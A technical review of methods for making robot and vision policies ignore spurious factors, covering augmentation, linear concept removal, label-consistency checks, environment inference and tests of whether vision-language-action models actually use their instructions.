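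Varying the textures and lighting raised success by an average of 10 percentage points across seven tasks. The effect ranged from a gain of 48.3 points for putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket to a loss of 11.4 points for opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside. Varying a property that seems harmless to change can therefore lower success on a particular task, even if it raises the average.

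*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple video game in which the randomised property is plainly needed. An agent moves right towards an obstacle and must jump at exactly the right distance from it. The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor can have 11 heights. The agent trains on 18 of the 286 combinations and is tested on the other 268. In a second version, the agent must jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. The table gives the percentage of test combinations that each method solved, averaged over 100 runs.

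| Training method | Original game | Red obstacles | Green obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regularisation | 17.8 | 19.5 | 100.0 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 6.2 | 99.6 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 37.9 | 100.0 |
| Both random convolution and policy similarity | 87.0 | 29.8 | 99.6 |

Random convolution nearly tripled success in the original game but cut it by two thirds on the red obstacles, which are no harder than the original ones. It had taught the agent to ignore colour, so the agent couldn't tell red obstacles from green ones. The green column shows none of this damage, because the agent can only move right or jump, and an agent that never jumps solves every green task.

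Agarwal and colleagues' own method takes its relevance labels from behaviour. It treats two situations as similar if the best actions in them, and in the situations that follow, are similar:

d(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ W(d)(what follows x, what follows y).

Here π* is the best policy, D measures how much its actions differ, W measures how much the later situations differ, and γ makes later differences count for less. Under this measure, a red and a green obstacle are far apart because only one requires a jump, while two identical obstacles on floors of different heights are close together.

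The same measure can test an alteration before anyone trains with it. If ψ(x) is the altered version of x, then d(x, ψ(x)) should be zero. Mirroring an image fails this test when the task is to reach a goal on the left or right, because the correct action flips too. Few people have the best policy available, but they can look at a few altered images and check whether the recorded action would still be correct.

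Alterations that move objects warrant particular caution. Jiang and colleagues shifted the target object by 10 centimetres in the wrist camera's training images but left the actions unchanged, simulating an error that an image generator might make. This lowered their main policy's average performance by 5.5 percentage points, although the size of the drop depended heavily on one task.

Even well-chosen augmentations cover only the variation that someone thought to include. Batra and Sukhatme prove that an agent immune to distractors must either keep relevant and irrelevant factors in separate parts of its representation or drop the irrelevant ones. They point out that achieving this through augmentation requires data for every variation of the irrelevant factors, which is a lot of data when there are many.

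### Removing a factor from the representation

Other methods try to remove the factor from the representation instead of changing the images. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the factor from the representation. In null-space projection, an engineer removes the direction that the probe uses, trains a new probe, and repeats until no probe can predict the factor. Adversarial removal instead trains the network to make the probe fail.

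Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that both methods can damage information the task needs, because the probe may use that information to detect the unwanted factor. Suppose one number in the representation encodes only brightness and predicts the brightness label perfectly. A standard probe is trained to find the widest possible gap between bright and dark examples, so it also gives some weight to the block's height if height helps to separate the examples closest to the dividing line.

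Let m be the number for height and p the number for brightness, both centred on zero. An ideal probe would use only p, the direction (0, 1), but suppose the trained one uses (0.6, 0.8). Projection subtracts that direction, and the new height number is

m − 0.6(0.6m + 0.8p) = 0.64m − 0.48p.

For a high block in a very bright room, with m = 1 and p = 2, this gives −0.32. A policy that relied on m alone now treats a high block as a low one, and the light in the room now affects its actions. A second round of projection would leave nothing, since only one direction remains.

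Kumar and colleagues tested this on "clean" text classifiers, which didn't use the unwanted factor, so a good removal method should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted factor was the presence of words like "no" and "never". Whenever that factor correlated with the right answer in the data, repeated projection reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. In two tasks with Twitter posts, accuracy fell below 60 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

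Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier already depended more on the unwanted factor when its accuracy began to drop than it had before the removal. Adversarial removal also made a clean classifier start using the unwanted factor. Kumar and colleagues recommend trying any removal method on a clean model first, which takes little effort and would have revealed both failures.

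Later methods avoid the faulty probe by working with covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities vary together. LEACE, from 2023, removes exactly the directions in which the representation x covaries with the unwanted factor z, so no linear classifier can predict z afterwards. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition to protect the task label y. Their method, SPLICE, finds the projection P that changes the representation least while satisfying

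PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy,

where Σ stands for a covariance.

This protects less than it seems to. Holstege and colleagues prove that retraining a linear model on the projected representation without regularisation gives predictions that depend only on which directions the projection removed. Rearranging what remains cannot restore the lost linear information.

Suppose height and brightness have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. Removing everything that covaries with brightness leaves only height minus 0.8 times brightness. A linear model can recover 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent of the variance in height from this remainder. SPLICE scales the remainder up to restore its original covariance with height, but a linear model still can't recover the other 64 percent. If the correlation were perfect, no projection could both remove the covariance with brightness and preserve the covariance with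 height. SPLICE is useful mainly when the layers after the projection stay fixed, as in a large language model that would be too expensive to retrain.

Separating correlated factors may do less harm than removing one of them. Träuble and colleagues found that training for fully independent components tends to mix correlated factors rather than separate them. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, require only that two components be independent given the previous action and one component's previous value. They tested their method on simulated control tasks in which colour correlated with properties such as joint positions. When the correlation changed, agents trained with the method earned 77 percent more reward on average than agents trained with the same algorithm without it.

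### Learning the mask from demonstrations

*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) uses no relevance labels. Its policy receives z = Ms, where s is a list of n inputs and M is an n-by-n matrix of weights that stays the same for every image. The weights in each row add up to one, so an input can gain weight in a row only if others lose it. The only training objective is to match the demonstrated actions. The block's position explains the expert's movements better than the table's colour does, so the position should receive more weight.

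In simulated tasks with distracting objects on the table, the mask ended up mostly as intended. It kept the arm, the target object and the goal, and pushed the background towards zero. Policies with the mask did better than those from four other methods in the scene they had trained on. After a change of table and lighting they were still usually the best, but every policy in the comparison lost at least 45 percent of its performance. (The abstract puts TransMASK's advantage in unfamiliar scenes at 30 percent or more, and the paper's list of contributions puts it at about 9 percent.)

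Parekh and colleagues think that much of the drop came from small weights left on some of the general image features that the policy received along with object outlines. The method assumes that each input describes one factor, which is true of the outlines but not of these features. When the lighting changed drastically, even a small weight let the change affect the policy.

The row totals also don't force the mask to drop anything. With n rows for n inputs, each row could select a different input, and the policy would keep them all. The demonstrations determine whether irrelevant inputs are dropped. If every high lift took place in bright light, the training objective doesn't favour the instruction over brightness. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that in small datasets an irrelevant input may also match the actions by chance and keep its weight.

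### When to be strict

Strict removal makes sense when the marks are reliable and the irrelevant factor will change a lot in deployment. Wang and colleagues' method, which gives the policy only the part of the representation meant to be relevant, had the best results in 9 of 15 simulated control tests with new colours or video backgrounds, and in 7 of 8 robotic manipulation tests. A policy that never receives the background can't react to it, whereas TransMASK's small leftover weights seem to have been enough to hurt performance.

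Brightness in the lifting task is a good candidate for strict removal if it varies independently of the block and no planned task depends on it. A person can check a single factor like this in a few minutes. Strict removal helps most when there are few demonstrations, because the agent then has little other evidence about what to ignore.

A soft penalty is the better choice when a language model writes thousands of masks that nobody reads, or when the instructions are vague. It also suits a dataset with enough demonstrations to override a wrong mark. The agent will stay somewhat sensitive to factors that really are irrelevant, and someone has to choose the penalty's strength, λ. A large λ effectively deletes the marked factors, so it's worth testing the chosen value on a few masks with deliberate mistakes.

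The soft penalty has one failure that more demonstrations won't fix. If a mask wrongly excludes the block's height but keeps brightness, and the two are strongly correlated in the recordings, the reward model can avoid the penalty by using brightness in place of height. The wrong mask can therefore cause the model to learn a shortcut that fits the demonstrations nearly as well.

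## Checking factor labels before training, and what the data cannot show

Checking the factor labels alone can expose some faults before training. A few hundred extra comparisons can reveal careless labelling, or two columns that record the same variation under different names. But no check on the labels can show that a factor matters to the task, and sometimes even the recorded actions can't show it.

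### Counting cycles

Suppose a person compares photographs A, B and C in pairs and says the block is higher in B than in A, higher in C than in B, and higher in A than in C. No three heights fit those answers, so at least one is wrong. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, called this pattern a circular triad. The three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular.

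The share of circular triads gives an estimate of the error rate. Let A, B, C be the true order from lowest to highest, and let each answer be wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. One cycle appears if only the comparison of A with C is wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)². The opposite cycle appears if A–B and B–C are both wrong and A–C is right, which has probability ε²(1 − ε). Together,

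ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε).

At an error rate of 5 percent, 4.75 percent of triples are circular. The share is 9 percent at an error rate of 10 percent, and 25 percent if the labeller guesses. Conversely, a circular share of c corresponds to an error rate of (1 − √(1 − 4c))/2. Error rates of 10 and 90 percent give the same c, as do 0 and 100 percent, so a column with every answer reversed contains no cycles, although looking at a handful of pairs is enough to catch the reversal.

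The check needs triples of images in which all three pairs have been compared. A random set of 1,024 pairs from 512 images, about the amount of labelling that weakly-supervised control needs, contains only about 11. It's better to pick 24 images and have someone compare all 276 pairs, which gives 2,024 triples. About 96 of these should be circular if 5 percent of the labels are wrong, 182 if 10 percent are wrong, and 506 if the labeller guesses.

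Free software can count the cycles. The function described in R Documentation's *circular* also gives the number expected from random choices and Kendall's coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest possible number. For 24 images, the largest possible number is 572, so a labeller who guesses scores about 0.12 and one with a 5 percent error rate scores about 0.83.

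Singh and Davidov (2026) developed tests that detect cyclic patterns with much more power than Kendall and Babington Smith's, including versions for sparse sets of comparisons. Their tests use the size of each difference as well as its direction, so labellers would also have to answer "how much higher?"

In practice, errors aren't independent. People mostly make mistakes on close calls, which produce few cycles. If someone compares every pair of the 24 images and makes a single mistake, the number of cycles equals the number of images that, in the true order, lie between the two they confused. Confusing the lowest with the highest creates 22 cycles, and confusing two neighbours creates none. The formula therefore underestimates the error rate when most mistakes are on close calls.

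Ties have the opposite effect. In the 2020 lifting data, the block lies on the table in 80 percent of the images. A labeller who guessed whenever the block lay on the table in both images, but otherwise made no mistakes, would produce circular answers in 0.8³ × 0.25 = 12.8 percent of triples, which the formula converts to an error rate of 15 percent. Labellers should therefore be able to answer "the same". *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method* (2017) extends Kendall and Babington Smith's index to comparisons with ties.

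Cycles can also come from a badly defined factor. A careful person asked which of two tables is more cluttered might count the objects for one pair of tables and judge how much the objects overlap for the next. More careful labelling won't help there, because the labels don't measure a single quantity.

### Comparing labellers and columns

A second labeller provides another estimate of the error rate. If two people make independent errors at rate ε, they disagree on a pair when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). The disagreement rate should therefore be twice the circular share, so the two figures can be checked against each other.

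- If the disagreement is much more than twice the circular share, the mistakes are mostly close calls, or the labellers have different things in mind. One may judge the block's height above the table and the other its height in the picture, and each column can be free of cycles.
- If the disagreement is much less than twice the circular share, the labellers probably make the same mistakes.

The same comparison works between two columns, such as "height" and "shadow size", by checking whether their answers for each pair of images are the same image. Random pairs are good enough here. The table gives the expected agreement. The rows with a correlation assume normally distributed factors and perfect labels.

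| What the two columns record | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated factors | 50% |
| Two factors with a correlation of 0.5 | 67% |
| Two factors with a correlation of 0.8 | 80% |
| One factor, with 10% errors in each column | 82% |
| One factor, with 5% errors in each column | 90.5% |
| One factor, with no errors | 100% |

Agreement near zero is just as suspicious as agreement near 100 percent, because opposite labels such as "brightness" and "darkness" describe the same factor. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated columns should agree in roughly 47 to 53 percent of cases. A short script can check all 36 pairs of columns in a nine-column dataset.

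An agreement of 82 percent could come from one factor with many labelling errors, or from two factors with a correlation of about 0.84. The cycle check can separate these cases. If about 9 percent of the triples in each column are circular, the columns may well record the same factor. If there are hardly any cycles, the columns record two correlated factors, unless the labelling errors are all in close comparisons.

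Column agreement misses some dependencies. A block's position determines its distance from the middle of the table, but if positions are spread evenly to both sides, the columns "further right" and "further from the middle" agree only half the time. Column agreement also misses a factor that depends on two others together.

### How much noise the training can take

In *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, Lee and colleagues tested how labelling errors affect the learned code. In the simulated pushing tasks with changing lights and one to three objects, they flipped each factor label with a probability of 5 or 10 percent. The correlation between the numbers in the code and the true factors was around 0.8 with 5 percent noise and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 with 10 percent.

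With 10 percent label noise, the code was about as accurate as one trained on 256 clean pairs in the three-object scene. That was too few pairs for an agent to outperform SkewFit there, so labels with that many errors may not be worth the trouble. But the experiment measured only the code and didn't train agents on the noisy versions.

Human labels gave results in a similar range. For photographs of a real arm with five blocks, the correlations with the blocks' true positions were between about 0.5 and 0.75. Labelling errors may partly explain why they were not higher, but the arm also hid blocks so often that Lee and colleagues had to use two cameras. A cycle count on a few dozen photographs would have helped separate the effect of labelling errors from that of hidden blocks.

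An estimate of the error rate might also help during training. The generator in this method produces pairs whose labels are always correct, so it can't exactly match a dataset in which a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple experiment would be to flip the generated labels at the same rate, which would make an exact match possible again, at least if the real errors are independent.

### Vision-language models as labellers

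Vision-language models can now answer thousands of such comparisons. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tested them as judges of image descriptions and of generated images, and found them most reliable when choosing between two candidates and least reliable when scoring a single one. Spelling out which dimensions to judge also helped.

The order of the images can influence the model's answer, so *GenArena* (2026) shows the model every pair in both orders and counts conflicting answers as a tie. For a factor dataset, this mostly removes close comparisons, which give the least informative labels.

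Some models give nearly the same results each time they judge a simple visual property. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), Claude's variability over three repeats was 0.95 percent for colourfulness and 1.90 percent for contrast. Other models varied more, especially when asked which image was better overall.

Repeatable answers can still be wrong. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) compared how three models and three people judged which of two images expressed a given value more strongly, with "about the same" as a third option. The models agreed with each other on 74 percent of the 60 pairs, but their majority agreed with the people's majority on only 38 percent, barely more than chance, so agreement among the models was a poor guide to their agreement with people. The people agreed with each other on just 54 percent, which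 suggests the question was hard, and models probably do much better at judging the height of a block.

Different models may make the same mistakes because they fail to use the image in the same cases. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on the image, for instance by blurring a region. In the three pairs of models it examines closely, both models tended to err on the same examples when neither responded much to such changes. Models from the same family were more alike on average than models from different families, so a second model is more useful as a check if it comes from a different family.

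The most useful safeguard is a small set of pairs with measured answers. Someone can put the block at known heights, photograph it with the camera the robot will use, and have the model compare 100 pairs. With that many pairs, an error rate near 5 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Unlike checking for cycles or agreement, this test would expose a model that consistently picks the block that appears further up in the picture.

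### Two worlds with the same data

"Shadow size" passes nearly all these checks when the lamp is fixed. The shadow has a real size, so careful labels contain no cycles. Two labellers will agree, and measurements with a ruler will confirm their answers. Only the column comparison shows a problem, because the shadow answers always match the height answers. Even then, we can't tell from the labels which of the two factors the task needs.

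Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, in general, the recorded actions can't reveal it. Their counterexample has two features and a label, and it translates easily to an arm that makes either a high or a low lift.

In one possible scenario, the shape of the block matters to the choice of lift. The person recording demonstrations uses a high lift for tall blocks and a low lift for flat ones 75 percent of the time. They also tend to have the lamp on for high lifts and off for low ones, more reliably on the second day than on the first.

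In the other world, a colleague uses the lamp to signal a high lift, and the person follows the signal in 85 percent of cases. After deciding on a lift, the person tends to pick a block of matching shape, but less often on the second day.

| | First day | Second day | Both days together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape matters: shape matches the lift | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape matters: lamp matches the lift | 80% | 90% | 85% |
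| Lamp matters: shape matches the lift | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Lamp matters: lamp matches the lift | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If someone mixes the two days together, both worlds produce the same data. Shape and lamp both match the lift in 63.75 percent of recordings (0.75 × 0.85), only the shape matches in 11.25 percent, only the lamp in 21.25 percent, and neither in 3.75 percent. An algorithm that receives only these recordings, however many it receives, must treat both worlds alike. If it discards the lamp, it removes a spurious factor in one world and creates a blind spot in the other.

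Lin and colleagues prove that whenever a spurious feature is correlated with the label, the same data could have come from a different division of features into relevant and spurious.

Disentanglement has a similar limit. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that learning separate factors from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Roughly, this is because many codes that mix the factors together describe the same images equally well. In their experiments, they couldn't identify well-disentangled models without some supervision, and better disentanglement didn't seem to reduce the data needed for later tasks. Ranking labels are one form of supervision.

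### Information that separates the worlds

The recording dates are enough to tell the lifting worlds apart, because only the feature that matters has the same relationship to the lift on both days. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) uses this idea. It treats each part of the data, such as one day's recordings, as an environment, and searches for a representation on which the same classifier works best in every environment.

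Often nobody has divided the data into environments, but other information is available, such as the time, the place or the camera. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, learns a division from this extra information Z. It looks for the division in which the current features are least stable, and at the same time for features that stay stable anyway. Under some technical assumptions, it finds the right features if Z meets two conditions, and both are necessary:

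H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every division ρ,

H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C > 0 for some division ρ.

Here Y is the right action, X_v the relevant features and X_s any spurious feature. The equality means that once the relevant features are known, Z gives no further information about the right action. The inequality means that each spurious feature's relationship to the action changes under at least one division.

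In the world where shape matters, the date satisfies both, but once the lamp is known, knowing the day reduces the uncertainty about the lift by only about 0.014 bits. With 100 recordings from each day, the change from 80 to 90 percent is only two standard errors, so being fairly sure of it takes several hundred.

The extra information must not be a direct cause or effect of the right action. Lin and colleagues tried both climate and location as Z when predicting land cover from satellite data. Accuracy on a new continent was 66.1 percent with location, 62.5 percent with climate and 58.3 percent with ordinary training. They attribute climate's lower score to the fact that climate itself helps to predict land cover, which breaks the equality.

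More kinds of information can help. In a smile-recognition task where smiling was correlated with gender in the training data, ordinary training reached 47.6 percent accuracy in the worst test setting. ZIN did no better with one extra annotation per photograph, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 67.3 percent with seven. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0 percent.

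This is a good reason for anyone recording demonstrations to keep the date, operator, camera and room with every file. Those records won't help with the shadow, though. Under a fixed lamp, its size has the same relationship to height every day, so no division of the recordings can expose it unless someone moves the lamp.

### Groups from a classifier's errors

Several methods try to do without such extra information by using a classifier's mistakes. They usually start with a model that relies on the shortcut. The examples it gets wrong are presumably those where the shortcut fails, and a second round of training gives them more weight or treats them as a separate group.

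Waterbirds is a standard test made up of pictures of birds. In its training data, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of the landbirds on land. Models are usually scored by their accuracy on the group where they do worst, such as waterbirds on land. Group DRO, which trains on whichever group has the highest loss, scores well but requires a group label for every training example.

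In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) briefly train an ordinary classifier, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and repeat those examples many times when training the final model. Over four datasets, this closed 75 percent of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. The method assumes that a briefly trained model has learned the shortcut and little else.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the first model to divide the data into two environments in which its features are as unstable as possible. They prove that the ideal first model relies only on the spurious feature. The division then separates the examples where that feature matches the label from those where it doesn't. A mixed model doesn't guarantee this separation. A simplified version of their method puts all examples with one label in one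 environment and the rest in the other, which makes every feature look unstable, even the relevant one. Lin and colleagues prove that this kind of division violates their first condition.

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) describes a method that looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part fails on the other. Both parts must have similar proportions of each label, and about three quarters of the data should go into the training part. In a language task about whether sentences contradict each other, accuracy was 79.4 percent after a random split and 27.8 percent after the learned one. In the learned training part, words like "no" appeared mostly with contradictions. The method assumes that the failure comes from a spurious factor. If the dataset contains wrong labels, the method can instead put the clean examples in one part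 and the mislabelled ones in the other. It is then a fairly good detector of labelling errors but a bad guide for training.

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that trains two networks on different halves of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, the method tends to replace the label the other network trains on with that wrong answer. With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90 percent confidence replaces the label with probability 0.8. This makes both networks rely more on whatever is quickest to learn. After training, the method puts every example that either network gets wrong under its original label into a second group.

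The older methods had a practical weakness in that they relied on a validation set with human-labelled groups to choose how long to train the first model. The table shows the worst-group accuracy, in percent, that Pezeshki and colleagues report with and without such labels. Some figures come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with labels | CelebA, without |
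|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment inference | 78.7 | 64.5 | 77.8 | 41.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 48.3 |
| Learning to split | – | 86.1 | – | 83.3 |
| XRM | – | 88.1 | – | 89.1 |
| Ordinary training | – | 66.4 | – | 54.3 |

In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. Without validation labels, the two older methods performed about as well as ordinary training or worse. Bao and Barzilay also point out that people had overlooked a simple alternative, which is to train a model to predict groups from a validation set with group labels, then use it to label the training data. Group DRO with those predicted groups beat the earlier methods by 4.8 percentage points on average.

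XRM needs no group labels, but the impossibility result still applies to it, so it relies on the assumption that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the relevant one. Lin and colleagues tested such assumptions on two datasets of coloured digits, using the same percentages as in the lifting example. The digit's shape determines the label in one dataset, and its colour does in the other. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label only 10 percent of the time.

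| Method | Test accuracy when shape matters | Test accuracy when colour matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the relevant feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Only IRM, which received the environments, did well on both. Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on the same two problems and got 71 percent when shape mattered and 57 percent when colour did. They acknowledge that someone with only the training data couldn't know whether to use XRM or ordinary training. A robot that sorts blocks by colour faces the second kind of problem, where colour matters. A method like XRM would tend to treat colour as the shortcut because it is easy to learn, even though the task needs it.

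*Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) makes the first model easier to obtain by using an ordinary, fully trained classifier, and groups the images by that classifier's internal representations. On coloured digits, 99.99 percent of the images in a typical cluster had the same colour, but only about 85 percent had the same label. The images with the less common label in each cluster are the ones where colour is misleading. Training IRM on groups built from them gave 68.0 percent accuracy, about the same as environment inference, without stopping the first model early. But this replaces one assumption with another, that clusters form around the spurious feature. Le and colleagues tested only the case where colour is spurious. If colour were the relevant feature, clusters formed by colour would lead the method to discard it.

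Newer comparisons have also found worse results than the original benchmarks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several correction methods with group labels that another algorithm had inferred. Scores were generally lower than with the true labels. They also varied a lot, probably because some validation sets had only two examples from each minority group, far too few for choosing a model.

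All these methods need some examples that contradict the shortcut. Bao and Barzilay note that learning to split can't detect the problem if every picture of a polar bear has snow and every picture of a white dog has grass. The same goes for robot datasets in which each task comes from a single laboratory, because a policy that relies on the background makes no errors there that could be used to infer groups.

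Where contradicting examples exist, a person can use the groups without trusting the algorithm's assumption. Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs without group labels. The planes it classified easily were mostly in blue skies and the deer on green landscapes, while those it got wrong had less typical backgrounds. Someone who knows what a plane is can see that the sky is the shortcut. For demonstrations, the equivalent is to train a small policy on half the recordings, list the recordings in the other half that it predicts worst, and have someone who knows the task watch them.

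## Testing a trained agent for information it does not use

Checks on a dataset can show that two factors are hard to tell apart, but not which of them an agent learned to use. Finding that out requires testing the trained agent. The easiest test is to remove an input and see whether the agent does worse.

### Taking the instruction away

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a benchmark depends on instructions by training a vision-language-action model on camera images alone and comparing it with one that also received instructions. Each model attempted 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, with 50 attempts per task. The model with instructions succeeded in 47.8 percent of attempts and the model without them in 44.6 percent. With 1,200 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the gap could be chance.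 The model without instructions also outperformed two other models that received them, which succeeded in 39.0 and 43.9 percent of attempts.

The 47.8 percent is therefore very weak evidence that the ordinary model follows instructions. The test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, and each scene suggests its own task, so a model can reach nearly the same score by recognising the scene.

The LIBERO benchmark shows when this stops working. In its Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene goes with one task, while in the Goal suite, ten tasks share the same scene. The table gives the percentage success rates without instructions. The last three rows come from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which left out the instruction only at test time, using models that were already trained.

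| Model | Instruction missing from | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' model | Training and testing | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Testing only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | Testing only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0 | Testing only | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

With instructions, all four models scored between 85 and 99 percent on every suite. Without them, none scored above about 10 percent on the Goal suite, which is what a policy would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

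Training a model without instructions shows how well it can perform from images alone. The result describes the data and the benchmark, and doesn't prove that an ordinary model, trained with instructions, ignores them. Lian and colleagues' ordinary model scored 97.4 percent on the Goal suite, so it clearly used the instructions there, even though images alone would have been nearly enough in the other suites.

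Removing the instruction only at test time tests the model that someone plans to use. But an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input, so success may drop either because the model relied on the instruction or because the empty one disrupted it. Either could explain why π0 scores only 28.0 percent on Spatial. A high score is easier to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT scores 98.2 percent on Object without the instruction, so it hardly needs it in those scenes.

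Lian and colleagues also trained both versions on recordings from real robots. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, which they consider comparable. In a simulator that looked quite different from the recordings, the version without instructions almost never succeeded, which they call the key evidence for a visual shortcut. But the version with instructions succeeded in 55.2 percent of attempts there, which suggests that it was getting something useful from them. The result is better evidence that a fairly low training loss doesn't guarantee a usable policy.

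Their remedy adds a training objective based on

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v),

which measures how much more likely the action a becomes when the policy has the instruction ℓ as well as the image v. This raised success from 47.8 to 52.6 percent on RoboCasa and from 55.2 to 66.5 percent in the unfamiliar simulator. Lian and colleagues also recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible, which they regard as the more fundamental solution.

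Removing an input works well for testing instructions, because the policy receives them separately from the camera image. A block's height is part of that image, so it can't be removed without changing the image. For such factors, it's more practical to change the factor and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### Changing one factor and keeping the rest

Test cases are most informative when a relevant factor and a suspected shortcut would lead to different actions. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of such cases, by pairing familiar LIBERO scenes with new instructions. The instructions for its 50 tasks specify objects that had only been part of the background, different target objects, longer sequences with new targets, or objects absent from the LIBERO training data. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

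A failed attempt could mean that the model ignored the instruction, or that it tried to follow the instruction and failed. To distinguish these cases, Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the robot completed the new task. They recorded the same two results for the old task, which was paired with the scene in training. The table gives average percentages, and a single attempt can count as touching both objects.

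| Model | Touched the new target | Touched the old target | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

The last column shows that OpenVLA-OFT completed a task it had not been asked to do in 78.6 percent of attempts, so its failures can't be explained by clumsiness. A test that recorded only success on the new task would not have revealed this.

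To check that the old target was attracting the arm, Fang and colleagues removed it from 15 of the scenes and kept the instructions the same. Averaged over the first three models, the share of attempts in which the arm touched the new target rose from 39.0 to 64.4 percent, and the success rate rose from 20 to 40 percent. Some of the extra contact may be accidental, because the arm had fewer wrong objects to touch, but the increase in success is harder to explain that way. Even without the old target, 60 percent of attempts failed, so the low scores on the new tasks partly reflect difficulty with the tasks themselves.

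A model can follow one kind of instruction and ignore another. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot arm, with 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene and one demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three drinks cans, the main task was to pick up the Coke. The arm reached for the correct can in all ten attempts when they asked for Sprite and in nine of ten when they asked for Fanta. In a scene with three identical cups, the main task was to pick up the middle one. The arm took the middle cup in eight of ten attempts when they asked for the left cup and in seven of ten when they asked for the right cup. Testing only the drinks would have suggested that the model followed instructions well.

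Fang and colleagues' remedy needs no change to the model. At each step it predicts a movement with the instruction, a₁, and a movement without it, a₀, and then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀).

With ω = 1, the formula gives the ordinary policy. A larger ω can only amplify a difference that the instruction already makes. The tests used ω = 1.5 for π0.5 and ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. When a separate model trained on images alone supplied a₀, success on the new tasks rose from 13.2 to 21.7 percent for π0.5, but only from 0.4 to 2.1 percent for OpenVLA-OFT.

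In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) reversed the test by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image. Their policy had learned short movements in a given direction, such as lowering an object or moving it to the left. They tested it on 100 cases for each kind of image. The table's second column shows the share of cases in which the arm moved towards the instructed side; random movement would give 0.5. The third shows the cosine similarity to the demonstrated direction, from −1 to 1.

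| Camera image | Moved towards the instructed side | Similarity to the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The one recorded with the instruction | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| None | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Another image of the same scene | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| An image from a movement in the opposite direction | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The policy performed almost perfectly when the image matched the instruction, but worse when it did not. Part of the drop may have come from conflicting inputs. Lin and colleagues swapped the image but kept the readings of the robot's own position fixed, so the two could disagree about where the arm was. A policy that had never received such inputs might behave oddly whatever it had learned about language.

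That problem affects the last two rows alike, so comparing them is more informative. When the image came from the opposite movement, the share fell from 0.66 to 0.35, far more than chance would explain. The direction suggested by the image pulled the arm away from the instruction, but it didn't control the arm completely, or the share would have been close to 0.02.

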